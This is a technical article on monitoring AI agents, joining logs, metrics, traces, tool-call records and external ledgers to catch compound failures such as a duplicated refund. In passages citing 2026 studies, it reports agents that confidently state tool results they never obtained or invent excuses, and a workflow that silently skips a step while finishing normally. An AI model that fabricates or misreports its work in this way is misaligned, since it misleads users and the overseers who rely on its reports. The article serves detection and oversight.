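# Detecting compound failures in AI agents by joining logs, metrics, traces and tool-call records

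## Agents, their telemetry and compound failures

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. The model itself only produces text, so to look up an order, send an email or move money it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs for it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a public specification for monitoring data, similarly describes an agent as a model that has access to external tools and can plan and execute a task on its own. One of its examples is an agent that completes a financial transaction.

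In a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, such as `create_refund` with an order number and an amount. The surrounding program runs that function, usually by sending a request over the network to a system that someone else operates, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then picks the next step, and the loop continues until the task ends. All the steps on one task form a session.

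Nobody can read every session of a busy agent, so operators depend on telemetry, the data that software emits about its own running. Each kind of telemetry is called a signal. OpenTelemetry's *Signals* lists logs, metrics and traces, and agents add tool-call records. Many failures are clear from a single signal. For example, a payment service that crashes fills the log with errors. A compound failure is one that becomes clear only when several signals are read together. To find one, an operator has to join the records, linking those from the same action or session, and then check the joined set for problems.

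### A refund that went out twice

In this invented example, a shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and a customer asks for £80 back. At 14:02:41 the agent calls its refund tool, which sends a request to a payment service. The request carries an idempotency key, k-1. If two requests arrive with the same key, the service treats the second as a repeat and pays only once.

The service commits the refund at 14:02:42, but its reply never arrives. After thirty seconds the tool's code stops waiting and retries, but it mistakenly generates a new key, k-2. The payment service therefore treats the retry as a new request, refunds another £80 and replies with a success message. The model receives only that message and tells the customer that £80 is on its way.

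### What each record contains

A log is a timestamped record of one event. OpenTelemetry's *Logs* recommends structured logs, with fixed fields that a program can parse, over free text. The agent in the example writes a line when the tool returns:

```
2026-09-14T14:03:12Z level=INFO service=refund-agent
order=A-1042 amount=80.00 currency=GBP msg="refund issued"
```

There is one such line, because from the agent's side there was one refund.

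A metric is a number measured over time, and it usually sums up many requests. OpenTelemetry's *Metrics* gives alerting as one of its uses. Here the shop counts how many requests to the payment service time out:

```
payment.request.timeouts window=14:00-15:00 count=5 total=2000 rate=0.25%
```

The shop's alert fires at 2%, which would have taken 40 timeouts in that hour, and there were only five. The metric also doesn't show which sessions those five belong to, because session identifiers are deliberately left out. A practitioners' account published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) warns against attaching them to metrics, since thousands of unique values can crash the server that stores the metrics.

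A trace is the record of one request or agent run across components. It consists of spans, and a span is one timed operation with a name, a start, an end, a status and a pointer to the operation that contains it. The refund session produces four:

```
span=a1 parent=-  refund_session             14:02:38-14:03:14 status=Unset
span=a2 parent=a1 execute_tool create_refund 14:02:41-14:03:12 status=Unset
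span=a3 parent=a2 POST /refunds              14:02:41-14:03:11 status=Error (timeout)
span=a4 parent=a2 POST /refunds              14:03:11-14:03:12 status=Unset
```

OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines "Unset" as the default status of an operation that completed without an error. The timeout marks only the span of the failed attempt, not those of the tool call or the session. This follows the guidance in OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors*, a document still in development: when a program retries or handles an error and the operation then completes, the error should not appear on that operation's span. The rule is sensible, since otherwise every recovered error would count as a failure, but it means that this trace ends without error. An engineer who noticed span a3 would learn little more, because the same four lines would appear if the first request had never reached the payment service, in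 which case the retry would have been harmless.

A tool-call record, finally, holds the name of the tool that the agent called, the arguments, the result and the time taken. In the format of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, it is a span with extra fields:

```
gen_ai.tool.name=create_refund
gen_ai.tool.call.id=call_81
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments={"order":"A-1042","amount":80.00}
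gen_ai.tool.call.result={"status":"succeeded","refund_id":"rf_502"}
```

The last two fields are opt-in because arguments and results may contain sensitive data. Under the default settings, an operator can therefore see that a refund call took place, but not the amount or the reply.

None of these records is false, and none would make a reasonable person pick up the phone. The payment service's ledger is an external record, one that the system on the other end of the call keeps for itself:

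```
14:02:42 refund=rf_501 order=A-1042 amount=80.00 key=k-1
14:03:12 refund=rf_502 order=A-1042 amount=80.00 key=k-2
```

The ledger looks normal on its own too, because shops sometimes make two equal partial refunds on one order. The problem appears only when someone compares the ledger, which shows two refunds, with the agent's log, which shows one.

### Three kinds of compound failure

Compound failures do not all have this shape, and a method that finds one kind may be useless for another.

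Some compound failures appear as weak deviations in several signals at once. Suppose an agent that normally finishes in about twelve steps takes sixteen, uses a third more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), repeats one tool call and answers slowly. Each of these also happens when the agent is working properly, so an alert on any one of them would either miss the problem or go off constantly. All four in one session suggest that the agent is stuck.

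AWS's *Debugging production agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability* demonstrates a failure that falls just outside this kind. The system prompt told an agent to keep trying until it got an exact answer, but its calculator kept returning values such as 24.954% when the prompt required 25.00%. The agent called the tool 86 times. The dashboard showed 266,900 tokens and an error rate of 0%, and one trace had 177 spans with an average latency of about 85 seconds, compared with a normal response time of one to five seconds. AWS treats heavy token use without errors as the sign of a loop, but an alert on token use alone would have caught this one. A loop that stopped after six attempts would be much harder to detect from any one signal.

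**Contradictory records** are each normal on their own, but they cannot all be true of a healthy session. The refund is an example. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) explains how such contradictions arise. It describes a tool call by the action *a* that the agent sends, the response *r* that it receives, and the states *S* and *S′* of the world before and after the call. A call is atomic if *r* faithfully encodes the change from *S* to *S′*, so that the call either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Real services break this condition in ordinary ways, for example when a reply is lost after the work is done, a database returns an old value just after a write, or a compound action half succeeds but still returns a success code. The paper separates the response channel, which is what the agent sees, from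 the effect channel, which is what happened on the server.

Only a record from the effect side could have exposed the second refund. The agent's log, trace and tool-call record are all on the response side, so adding more detail to them would not have helped. Agent developers seldom combine records from the two sides. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found only a few logging approaches that combine information from inside the agent's software with observation from outside it.

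Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tested one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two office tasks in a small simulator that injected timeouts, stale reads, partial writes and conflicts. In the invoice task, at the highest fault level, the agent produced duplicate effects in 19 of 25 runs (76%), but 24 runs (96%) ended in a state that passed every check of task success. At least 18 runs therefore passed the checks despite duplicate effects, and a monitor that checked only for task success would have missed them. The 76% rate does not carry over directly to real agents, because the simulator made 35% of calls time out after dispatch, and the prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

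**Silent chains.** An early step goes wrong without an error, and the later steps build on it and all report success. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, show how easily the early step can arise. They sent four queries to one commercial search endpoint, varying only the spelling and format of the parameters:

| Seniority | Employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| vice_president | "51,200" | 0 |
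| vp | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| vp | (no filter) | 160,884 |

All four queries returned HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, and no error field. The vendor's format for a range uses a comma. The query with a hyphen returned exactly the same count as the query with no size filter, which suggests that the server ignored the filter. An agent that wrote the hyphen would get a count almost six times too large. It could then compute a market share from that count, draft a memo and send it, with every step recorded as a success.

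*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, sets three conditions for a silent failure: the call appears successful, the returned information is insufficient for the task (for instance, incomplete or ambiguous), and nothing adequately discloses this to the downstream user or agent. It calls the spread of such failures through higher layers "silent amplification". The errors need not be subtle. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) concerns responses in which the format and status code are fine "and the number is wrong".

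Capable models notice some tool failures but miss others. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made tools fail on purpose. Agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of cases, but in 6–26% of the faulted runs they ended by confidently asserting a specific result they had never obtained. The damage occurred when the agent first accepted faulty data, before any retry. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a similar range using a different method. Between 10% and 25% of the time, varying with the prompt, agents either stated a value they lacked or made up an excuse for not giving it. What mattered most by far was whether the tool's response signalled the failure. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Both ranges cover only cases in which a tool failed, not all sessions. The useful evidence is at the tool call, several steps before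 the confident answer that a reviewer would see.

These kinds of failure overlap. If the refund agent then updated the customer's balance from its own log, the contradiction would start a chain. The discarded filter in the search example can't be seen in a single call, though it is fairly obvious to anyone who compares two.

### Detection, and how to score it

This section is about detecting failures, which is a separate job from finding their causes. In the refund case, the detector raises an alarm because one logged refund matches two ledger entries. An engineer might need hours to establish the cause, a lost reply combined with a retry that changed the key. The alarm is useful before then, since the shop can stop the next duplicate or recover the money. People can also get the cause wrong. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) points out that when a program ties several tools together,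 one tool's runtime error passes downstream and people then blame the model's logic.

Several measures describe how good a detector is. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 refund sessions contain a double payment, and that a detector raises an alarm on 18 of those 20 and on 100 of the 9,980 healthy sessions (the numbers are again invented). The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures, here 0.2%.

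The detector's recall, the share of real failures that it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of healthy cases that it flags, is about 1%. Despite these good results, its precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, is 18 out of 118, or about 15%, so the person who answers the alarms finds nothing wrong about five times out of six.

Many detectors give each session a score and let the operator set the threshold for an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen healthy session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares one failure with one healthy session at a time, it doesn't account for how rare failures are. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still overwhelm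 its operators with false alarms.

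## Why monitoring one signal misses some failures

The benefit of combining several weak signals depends on the method used and the form of the failure. A calculation with four signals illustrates how large the differences can be.

### Four weak signals

The stuck agent's step count, token use, repeated calls and response time were all somewhat high. Each can be expressed as a score, the number of standard deviations above its average in healthy sessions. We assume for now that healthy scores are normally distributed and independent, so a high value of one doesn't make high values of the others any more or less likely. The operator will accept a total false positive rate of 0.135%, or 27 false alarms in 20,000 healthy sessions. This rate equals the chance that a single healthy score exceeds 3. We also assume that the failure raises all four scores by 2.

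An operator who watches only one signal sets the threshold at 3. The failing sessions have scores centred on 2, one standard deviation below the threshold, so about 16% of them cross it.

If an alarm fires when any one of the four signals crosses its threshold, a healthy session has four chances to trigger it, so each threshold has to be higher. To keep the total false-alarm rate at α over k tests, each test can have a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), a rule that *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) credits to Tippett in 1931. Here that is 0.034% per signal, which puts each threshold at 3.40. A score centred on 2 exceeds 3.40 about 8.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four such scores does is 1 − (1 − 0.081)⁴, or about 29%.

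The third option is to add the four scores and set one threshold on the sum. The variances of independent scores add, so the healthy sum has a standard deviation of √4 = 2, and a threshold of three standard deviations is 3 × 2 = 6. The failure adds 2 to each score, which moves the mean of the sum to 8, one standard deviation above the threshold, so the alarm catches about 84% of these failures. Summing works because the four shifts add in full while the random variation partly cancels.

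That figure holds only if the four signals are independent, but the stuck agent's signals are correlated. An agent that takes more steps also uses more tokens and more time, even when nothing is wrong. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the sum is 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, its standard deviation is 3.16, and the threshold has to rise to 9.49. Failing sessions still centre on 8, so the sum catches only about 32% of them. With perfect correlation, the sum would catch 16%, the same as one signal alone.

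Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, argue that independence is a milder assumption than it looks, because an operator can model how the signals normally move together and monitor only what the model doesn't predict (the residuals). For an agent, that might mean monitoring token use beyond what the number of steps would explain. Monitoring residuals is good advice in general, but it would not restore the 84% here, because no method with the same false positive rate can outperform the sum when the shifts are all equal and the correlations are all equal.

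In the opposite case, the scores are again independent, but a failure raises one of them by 4 and leaves the other three unchanged. The any-of-four alarm catches about 73% of these failures, because a score that centres on 4 usually passes 3.40. The sum also centres on 4, since the other three scores add only noise, but its threshold is 6, so it catches about 16%.

| Alarm | All four rise by 2, independent | All four rise by 2, correlation 0.5 | One rises by 4, independent |
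|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 16% | 16% | 84% if it is the one that moved, otherwise 0.1% |
| Any of four | 29% | 22% | 73% |
| Sum of four | 84% | 32% | 16% |

If the scores are independent, the two failures are equally far from normal in total (√(4 × 2²) = 4) and differ only in how the deviation is spread across the signals. If two scores rise by 2.83 each, the total distance is the same, and the methods perform almost equally well, at 49% for any-of-four and 43% for the sum.

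So the better method depends on the form of the failure, and not only in this example. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) recounts a general result that, for independent tests, any combining rule that never treats stronger evidence as weaker is the best possible rule against some alternative. In monitoring, the choice depends on how many data streams the change affects, according to *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024). An operator rarely knows that in advance. Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that filters out the streams that appear unchanged and sums the rest. The 2024 paper reports that in practice one version of this does about as well as the plain sum when many streams change and better when few do.

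However, none of these alarms would catch the double refund, because they all trigger on scores that are too high, and in that case only the difference between the log and the ledger was wrong. Liu and colleagues state that their method does not cover changes in the relation between streams.

### Which failures show in which signal

The direct evidence on whether failures tend to change one signal or several comes from ordinary distributed services. These are mostly microservice systems, in which many small programs call one another over a network.

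The most detailed counts come from Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multimodal Failure Detection for Microservice Systems*, who used them to motivate AnoFusion, an early model that combined metrics, logs and traces. The data, which CloudWise published, cover two weeks of a system with ten running instances and deliberately injected failures. The paper lists what typically happened in each kind of data:

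| Failure | Metrics | Logs | Traces | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR code not generated | memory use rises | – | – | 505 |
| System stuck | memory use falls | – | – | 16 |
| Login failure | – | errors | a call takes 11 s | 527 |
| File not found | – | – | a call takes 1.5 s | 36 |
| Access denied | – | errors | a call takes 1.1 s | 15 |

Of these 1,099 failures, 557 (51%) belong to types that appear in only one kind of data, so a rule that required evidence from two kinds would miss them. No type appears in all three. Metrics cover 47% of the failures, logs 49% and traces 53%. Metrics and traces together cover all of them.

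These proportions depend on which failures the testers chose to inject, so they don't measure how often each type occurs in practice. A dash can mean either that the researchers found no anomaly or that the data was missing. The table also doesn't set an upper limit on what one signal can detect, because LogAnomaly, a detector that reads only logs, reached 96% recall on the same system. This may be partly because more than half of its alarms were false, and because the paper scores time windows and averages over instances, while the table counts failures. The logs may also have contained weaker signs of failure that the table doesn't list.

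The limits of a single signal are clearer in the paper's other system, which belongs to a commercial bank. Professional operators injected resource, network and application failures into it. Detectors that used only metrics or only logs had recalls between 28% and 41%, and one that used only traces reached 70%. When Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote among a metric, a log and a trace detector, recall was 34%, about half that of the trace detector alone. They attribute the low recall to failures that appear in only one kind of data.

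A newer comparison, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Cross-Modal Knowledge Transfer for Multimodal Anomaly Detection in Microservice Systems*, covers metrics and logs:

| Anomaly | Metrics | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Thread blocking | response time rises | – |
| Request timeout | timeout rate rises | warning |
| Login failure | – | error |
| Database connection failure | error rate rises | error |

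This table illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure it, since it has no counts and is there to motivate the paper's model. Like the older table, it shows login failures appearing in logs but not in metrics. The paper adds that the two signals may appear at different times. A log may carry an early warning such as "request timeout" that doesn't necessarily indicate a critical failure, and the log events may have thinned out or stopped by the time the metrics deviate badly. A detector that required both signals in the same minute could therefore miss a failure that appeared in both logs and metrics.

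*Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges metrics, logs and traces separately and raises an alarm if any of the three looks wrong. When the researchers replaced that rule with a majority vote, recall on three public datasets of injected faults fell from 94% to 65%, from 93% to 70% and from 90% to 56%, while precision rose to between 93% and 97%. They conclude that failures in such systems often appear in a single kind of data.

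That reading is reasonable, but the test can't show whether a failure left the other two kinds of data untouched or moved them too little to cross their thresholds, because a vote treats both as "no anomaly". In the arithmetic above, any-of-four suits failures that leave the other data untouched, while a sum suits those that move it slightly. The drop in recall is therefore evidence against voting, but it doesn't show that an any-of rule is the best replacement.

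### Averages and rare cases

Summarizing a signal can also discard evidence that the original data contained. This usually happens with metrics. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers monitor their services, gives the example of a web service with an average response time of 100 milliseconds, where 1% of requests might easily take 5 seconds. Those slow requests would account for half of the average, which would still look fast. A fault that made one request in 10,000 take 5 seconds would add about half a millisecond to the average.

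When 1% of calls to a service are slow, more than 1% of agent sessions can be affected, because one session makes many calls. If 1% of calls take 5 seconds and slow calls occur independently, a session with 20 calls to that service has an 18% chance of at least one 5-second wait.

Averaging over time also hides problems. Google warns that CPU load measured over a minute can miss even fairly long spikes that slow down the worst requests. For response times, it recommends counting the requests in each range, such as 30 to 100 milliseconds and 100 to 300 milliseconds, so that a small share of slow requests stays visible.

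Monitoring an average can also trigger needless alerts. Google's storage service Bigtable once had a performance target based on the mean, which was strongly affected by the slowest 5% of requests. The team received a large number of alerts, most of them not worth acting on, and often missed the problems that did affect users.

### Gray failure

Operators also rely on health checks, in which a monitor tests at intervals whether a component is working. A component can pass every check and still not work properly for the programs that call it. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which is based on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, gave this problem its standard definition. A gray failure occurs when at least one app that uses a system finds it unhealthy while the system's observer, which gathers information about its health, finds it healthy.

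In a gray failure, users experience a problem that the observer doesn't detect, so nothing triggers a repair. The paper's simplest example is a server whose request-handling module has frozen while another module keeps sending the server's heartbeat, the regular "still alive" message. The other combinations are less troublesome. If neither the users nor the observer detects a problem, there is either no fault or, at worst, a minor one that hasn't yet affected anyone. If both detect a problem, the repair process starts. If only the observer does, it has either raised a false alarm or caught a fault before users noticed.

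In one of the Azure cases, some virtual machines lost much of their network connectivity, for example because of a driver bug. The failure-detection manager received their heartbeats through an agent on the host computer, which communicated with each virtual machine locally. The heartbeats therefore never crossed the faulty network path, and the manager treated the machines as healthy until a customer complained. In one such incident, network traffic counters inside the virtual machine had dropped soon after the fault began, but the manager didn't check them.

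Redundancy can make matters worse, because each extra switch is another device that can drop packets at random. Data centres have several core switches so that traffic can go around one that crashes, but routing protocols generally don't avoid one that drops packets at random. If a request fans out into *m* messages over *n* core switches, the chance that a particular switch carries at least one of them is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With four switches and 20 messages, that is 99.7%. Almost every request therefore sends at least one message through the faulty switch, even though neighbouring devices still detect it as working.

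Huang and colleagues describe how a fault such as a memory leak typically progresses. The system suppresses it at first, then it becomes a gray failure, and finally it causes a complete breakdown that the observer notices too late. To catch problems earlier, they recommend monitoring several aspects of health and pooling observations from many components, since in many of their cases no single component could have detected the problem. They also write that gray failure lies behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on their experience at Azure and give no count.

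*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) extends the idea to an AI personal assistant that exchanges messages with its user over WhatsApp and Discord. In one incident, the agent saved "task complete" notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The software around the agent treated any content in that file as a signal to have the model reply with only an acknowledgement code if nothing needed attention. The message gateway then removed the code before delivery, so the user got no reply to any message for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed. Checking whether each incoming message led to a non-empty outgoing one would have exposed the problem quickly.

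Wu documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which a system was failing while all its automated indicators stayed green. A person reading the assistant's output eventually caught roughly 70% of them. The study covers one system, which Wu designed and operates. It includes only incidents that the automated checks missed at first, so it can't show what share of all failures such checks miss.

### Success codes and wrong content

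A request can return a success code with the wrong content, as when the search endpoint ignored a badly formatted filter. Google's chapter classifies an HTTP 200 response with wrong content as an implicit error. It notes that counting error codes at the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, can catch most requests that fail outright. Detecting wrong content requires an end-to-end test, which sends a request with a known answer and checks the response.

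An agent can also report success itself after skipping part of a task. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested a workflow built with LangGraph, a framework in which developers lay out an agent's possible steps in advance. When several failures coincided in a way the workflow's design hadn't anticipated, the workflow dropped a step and finished normally, with no crash, error or warning in the log. This happened in 3 of 19 scenarios (16%). The benchmark is small, and the paper uses it to promote a competing design, so the percentage is weak evidence about LangGraph workflows in general. But this kind of failure doesn't depend on the framework. A step that never ran leaves no failed span or error code, so an operator can notice its absence only by comparing what the agent did with a separate account of what the task required.

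## What agents and external systems record

An operator can compare two accounts of a task only if someone recorded both. Records of an agent's work come from five places: the agent's own software, the model provider, a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, the operating system, and the system that the agent calls. For the refund that went out twice, they would contain the following, assuming that everyone had switched on the recording of content:

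| Capture point | Who controls it | Record of the double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | the shop's developers | one successful refund call, with a timed-out request inside it |
| Model provider | the provider | the model's request for one £80 refund, and the success message it received |
| Gateway in front of the payment service | the shop's platform team | two requests with different idempotency keys, and a reply to the second only |
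| Operating system | whoever runs the machine | two outgoing requests, half a minute apart |
| Payment ledger | the payment company | two refunds |

The gateway's record already looks suspicious, because a retry should reuse the first key, but only the ledger shows that both requests paid out.

### Inside the agent

Engineers usually start with instrumentation, which is code inside the agent's framework that emits telemetry as the agent runs. It captures the most context because the framework handles every prompt, tool call and result. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude models, describes a span for each turn of the agent's loop, with child spans for each model request and tool call. Each tool span records the wait for permission separately from the execution, so an engineer can tell whether the tool or the human approver was slow. If the agent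 hands work to a second agent (a subagent), the subagent's spans appear under the call that started it.

Instrumentation records only the events it was set up to capture. LangChain, which makes a widely used agent framework, offers a wrapper that traces Anthropic's hosted agents. It records a session's top-level events but not the work of subagents, because subagent events travel on a separate stream. Records may also not show which customer an agent was working for. When one deployment of the Agent SDK serves many customers, its records identify the deployment's credential, and developers have to add each customer's identity themselves.

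Instrumenting a framework also takes time. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers have to find places to hook into the framework, map its operations to standard names, test the output and maintain the instrumentation as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this while engineers review the plan and the code.

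### At the model provider

The model provider can see the prompts, the tool calls the model generates, and the tool results the agent sends back as text. It normally can't see the tool itself.

In October 2026, Anthropic launched trace export for the Claude Platform in public beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that developers can send traces to their existing monitoring tools from the Messages API (which programs use to call the models), Claude Managed Agents (which Anthropic hosts) and the Claude SDKs. Trace export helps most with Managed Agents, because their operators can't install instrumentation on Anthropic's machines.

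A program that calls a model traditionally sends the whole conversation with every request, so a copy of the last request contains most of the session. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a beta feature from 2 November that keeps the conversation on the server, so each later request carries only the new messages. Anthropic deletes the stored conversation within an hour of its last use. Anyone who records these requests then needs all of them to rebuild the whole session.

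Providers also keep audit logs. @IT's *「シャドーClaude」対策が可能に Anthropicが「Compliance API」公開* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article, describes the Compliance API that Anthropic opened to Claude Platform customers in March 2026. The API reports logins, new API keys, changed permissions and file downloads, but not exchanges with the model. Recording starts only when the customer activates the API, so an investigator who activates it after a failure can't retrieve earlier events.

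### At a gateway

A gateway is a server through which agents send requests to models or tools. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, a vendor's description of its own product, says that the gateway records a span for every model or tool call that passes through it. The span for a tool call includes the identity behind the call and a status such as completed, error or denied by policy. The gateway also records calls from uninstrumented scripts, as long as the scripts send their traffic to its address.

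However, an agent that runs a shell command or contacts a service directly leaves no record at the gateway. What the gateway records also depends on its position. In the refund case, the tool's own code sent the retry, so a gateway between the agent and the tool would have recorded one call, while one between the tool and the payment service would have recorded two requests.

### In the operating system

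eBPF is a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can observe other software without changing it. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF tool on 30 October. The tool uses eBPF and some instrumentation specific to each language's runtime to capture request rates, errors, response times and the dependencies between services. AgentSight, a research system, uses eBPF to record an agent's exchanges with the model and the agent's effects on the machine.

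Operating-system monitoring records processes, files and network traffic, so it can capture actions that bypass the agent framework, such as file deletions by a script that the agent wrote and ran. Someone still has to work out which session each record belongs to. The monitoring covers only the local machine, so it can show that a request was sent to a payment service, but not what the service did with it.

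### In the called system

Only the called system's log records the effect of a call, which has to be inferred from the records at every other capture point. Sometimes a third company holds that log. For example, Verdict's *AWS introduces Claude Platform to global customers* describes a version of the Claude Platform that Anthropic operates but whose audit logging goes through CloudTrail, AWS's audit-log service.

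An external system's log usually lacks the reason for an action. A payment ledger contains an amount, an order and a key, but not the session or prompt, and if fifty agents share one credential, all their refunds appear under the same shop. The company that owns the log also decides which fields to expose and how long to keep them. A shop can change its own instrumentation in an afternoon, but it has to ask the payment company for a new field.

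### What research on agent logging covers

The survey of 90 studies by Wang and colleagues compares agent logging methods by where they record, what they record and how. The methods cover individual model and tool calls well, along with inputs, outputs, timings and token counts. They record links between agents, or between an agent and another system, less consistently. The survey points out that records of an exchange must cover both ends and also preserve who took part and how they were related.

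Reasoning and permissions appear in fewer methods. The survey counts permission information only if a record shows what the agent was allowed to do, such as its access scope, and not just which agent acted. It attributes the gap to how easy each kind of information is to collect. Software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to deliberately expose the agent's plan or attach its authorization. If the original log omits them, analysts can only guess at them later.

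Most methods capture data inside the agent's software. The few that also capture data from outside have to match what they observe at the boundary to a particular agent and step. One of these methods organizes an agent's intentions, observations and changes of plan into steps and adds the system operations visible from outside.

These findings describe research better than industry practice. The comparison of logging methods is based on 16 of the 90 studies, and the survey excludes industrial documentation without enough technical and empirical detail. Commercial tools already fill some of the gaps. For example, Anthropic's Agent SDK emits an event for each decision to allow or deny a tool call and another when the permission mode changes.

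### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

If every framework and gateway names its fields differently, each comparison has to begin with a translation. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are a shared list of names and meanings for telemetry fields. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a database vendor's guide, recounts that the project formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group began with calls to models and later added agents and tools. Three spans cover most of an agent's work:

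| Span name | What it covers | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent {agent}` | one run of an agent | agent name, ID and version; conversation ID |
| `chat {model}` | one call to a model | model requested, model that answered, tokens in and out, reason for stopping |
| `execute_tool {tool}` | one tool call | tool name, call ID, arguments, result |

An operation that ends in an error also carries `error.type`. The conventions record the requested model and the model that responded in separate fields because a general model name can point to a specific dated version. If an agent's behavior suddenly changes, the field for the responding model may show that the provider changed the version behind the name.

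Some of these fields are less dependable than the table suggests. The conversation ID, which links the traces of a session, is required only when it is available, and an application that manages its own chat history may have to add it. OpenTelemetry also warns that the provider recorded by the instrumentation may not be the actual provider. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program may use OpenAI's client library to reach another company's model. Wang and colleagues similarly note that agent log records with the same structure don't necessarily have the same meaning.

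The two most used metrics measure how long each model operation took and how many tokens it used. They break these figures down by operation, model and provider, but not by session. The stuck agent, for example, took sixteen steps instead of twelve. If each step used a normal number of tokens, every measurement would look normal. Only the session's total would be high, and an operator would have to calculate it from the spans.

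### Tool calls through MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the programs that provide tools, which are called MCP servers. The conventions define a client span on the agent's side of each call and a server span on the other. If the shop moved its refund tool to an MCP server, the trace would look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent              INTERNAL   agent
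├── chat {model}                       CLIENT     agent
├── tools/call create_refund           CLIENT     agent
│   └── tools/call create_refund       SERVER     MCP server
│       ├── POST /refunds (timeout)    CLIENT     MCP server
│       └── POST /refunds              CLIENT     MCP server
└── chat {model}                       CLIENT     agent
```

`INTERNAL` means the agent runs in the same process as the program that invoked it, and `CLIENT` marks a request to something else. The server's spans are nested under the agent's only if both sides pass along the trace's identifier. Otherwise, as Greptime explains, the agent and the server produce two unconnected traces, and the agent's trace doesn't show the retry.

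MCP spans also record the method, the protocol version and an MCP session ID. Four metrics measure how long operations and sessions last, on the client and on the server. Under a further rule, if the agent's framework already has a span for a tool call, the MCP instrumentation adds its fields to that span instead of creating another. Otherwise one refund call could appear as two, and a detector that looks for repeated calls would raise a false alarm.

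### Whether the conventions are stable

The evidence indicates that OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions were still in development in August 2026, although Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, an article on a technology news site, states that the project stabilized them in June. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository that month, which OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms without mentioning stability. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. A version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* from before the move carries the same label. Shah's article also lists a field called `gen_ai.system`, which the project had already replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37.

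Field names can still change, and different versions already coexist. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing instrumentation to keep their current version as the default and let users opt in to the newest one, so two services in the same company can use different names for the same thing. Cloudflare's gateway documentation, *OpenTelemetry*, says that the gateway's spans follow the conventions, but it lists the provider as `gen_ai.model.provider` and the prompt as `gen_ai.prompt_json` instead of the standard `gen_ai.provider.name` and `gen_ai.input.messages`. A search for the standard names would miss both fields in those spans without returning an error.

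### Prompt and tool content

The conventions make recording prompts and model outputs opt-in, as they do for tool arguments and results, because this content is likely to include personal data that anyone with access to the traces could read. Messages can also be too large for a span. The conventions allow an operator to leave the content out, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a link on the span. According to Greptime, the specification recommends separate storage for production systems with a lot of telemetry or sensitive data, because that storage can have its own access rules and deletion dates.

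Leaving the content out limits which failures an operator can find. With tool names alone, the shop could compare the number of refund calls with the number of ledger entries, but it couldn't match a call to an order or tell whether an £80 refund had gone out as £800. The search whose filter the server ignored would look like any other.

The shop could keep only the fields it needs for matching and replace each order number with a keyed hash, a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same order number always produces the same code, so two records still match without revealing the number. If the shop replaced every number with "[redacted]" instead, it could no longer match records by order number. An ordinary hash, which uses no key, would be weaker because someone could calculate the codes for all possible order numbers and compare them with the codes in the records.

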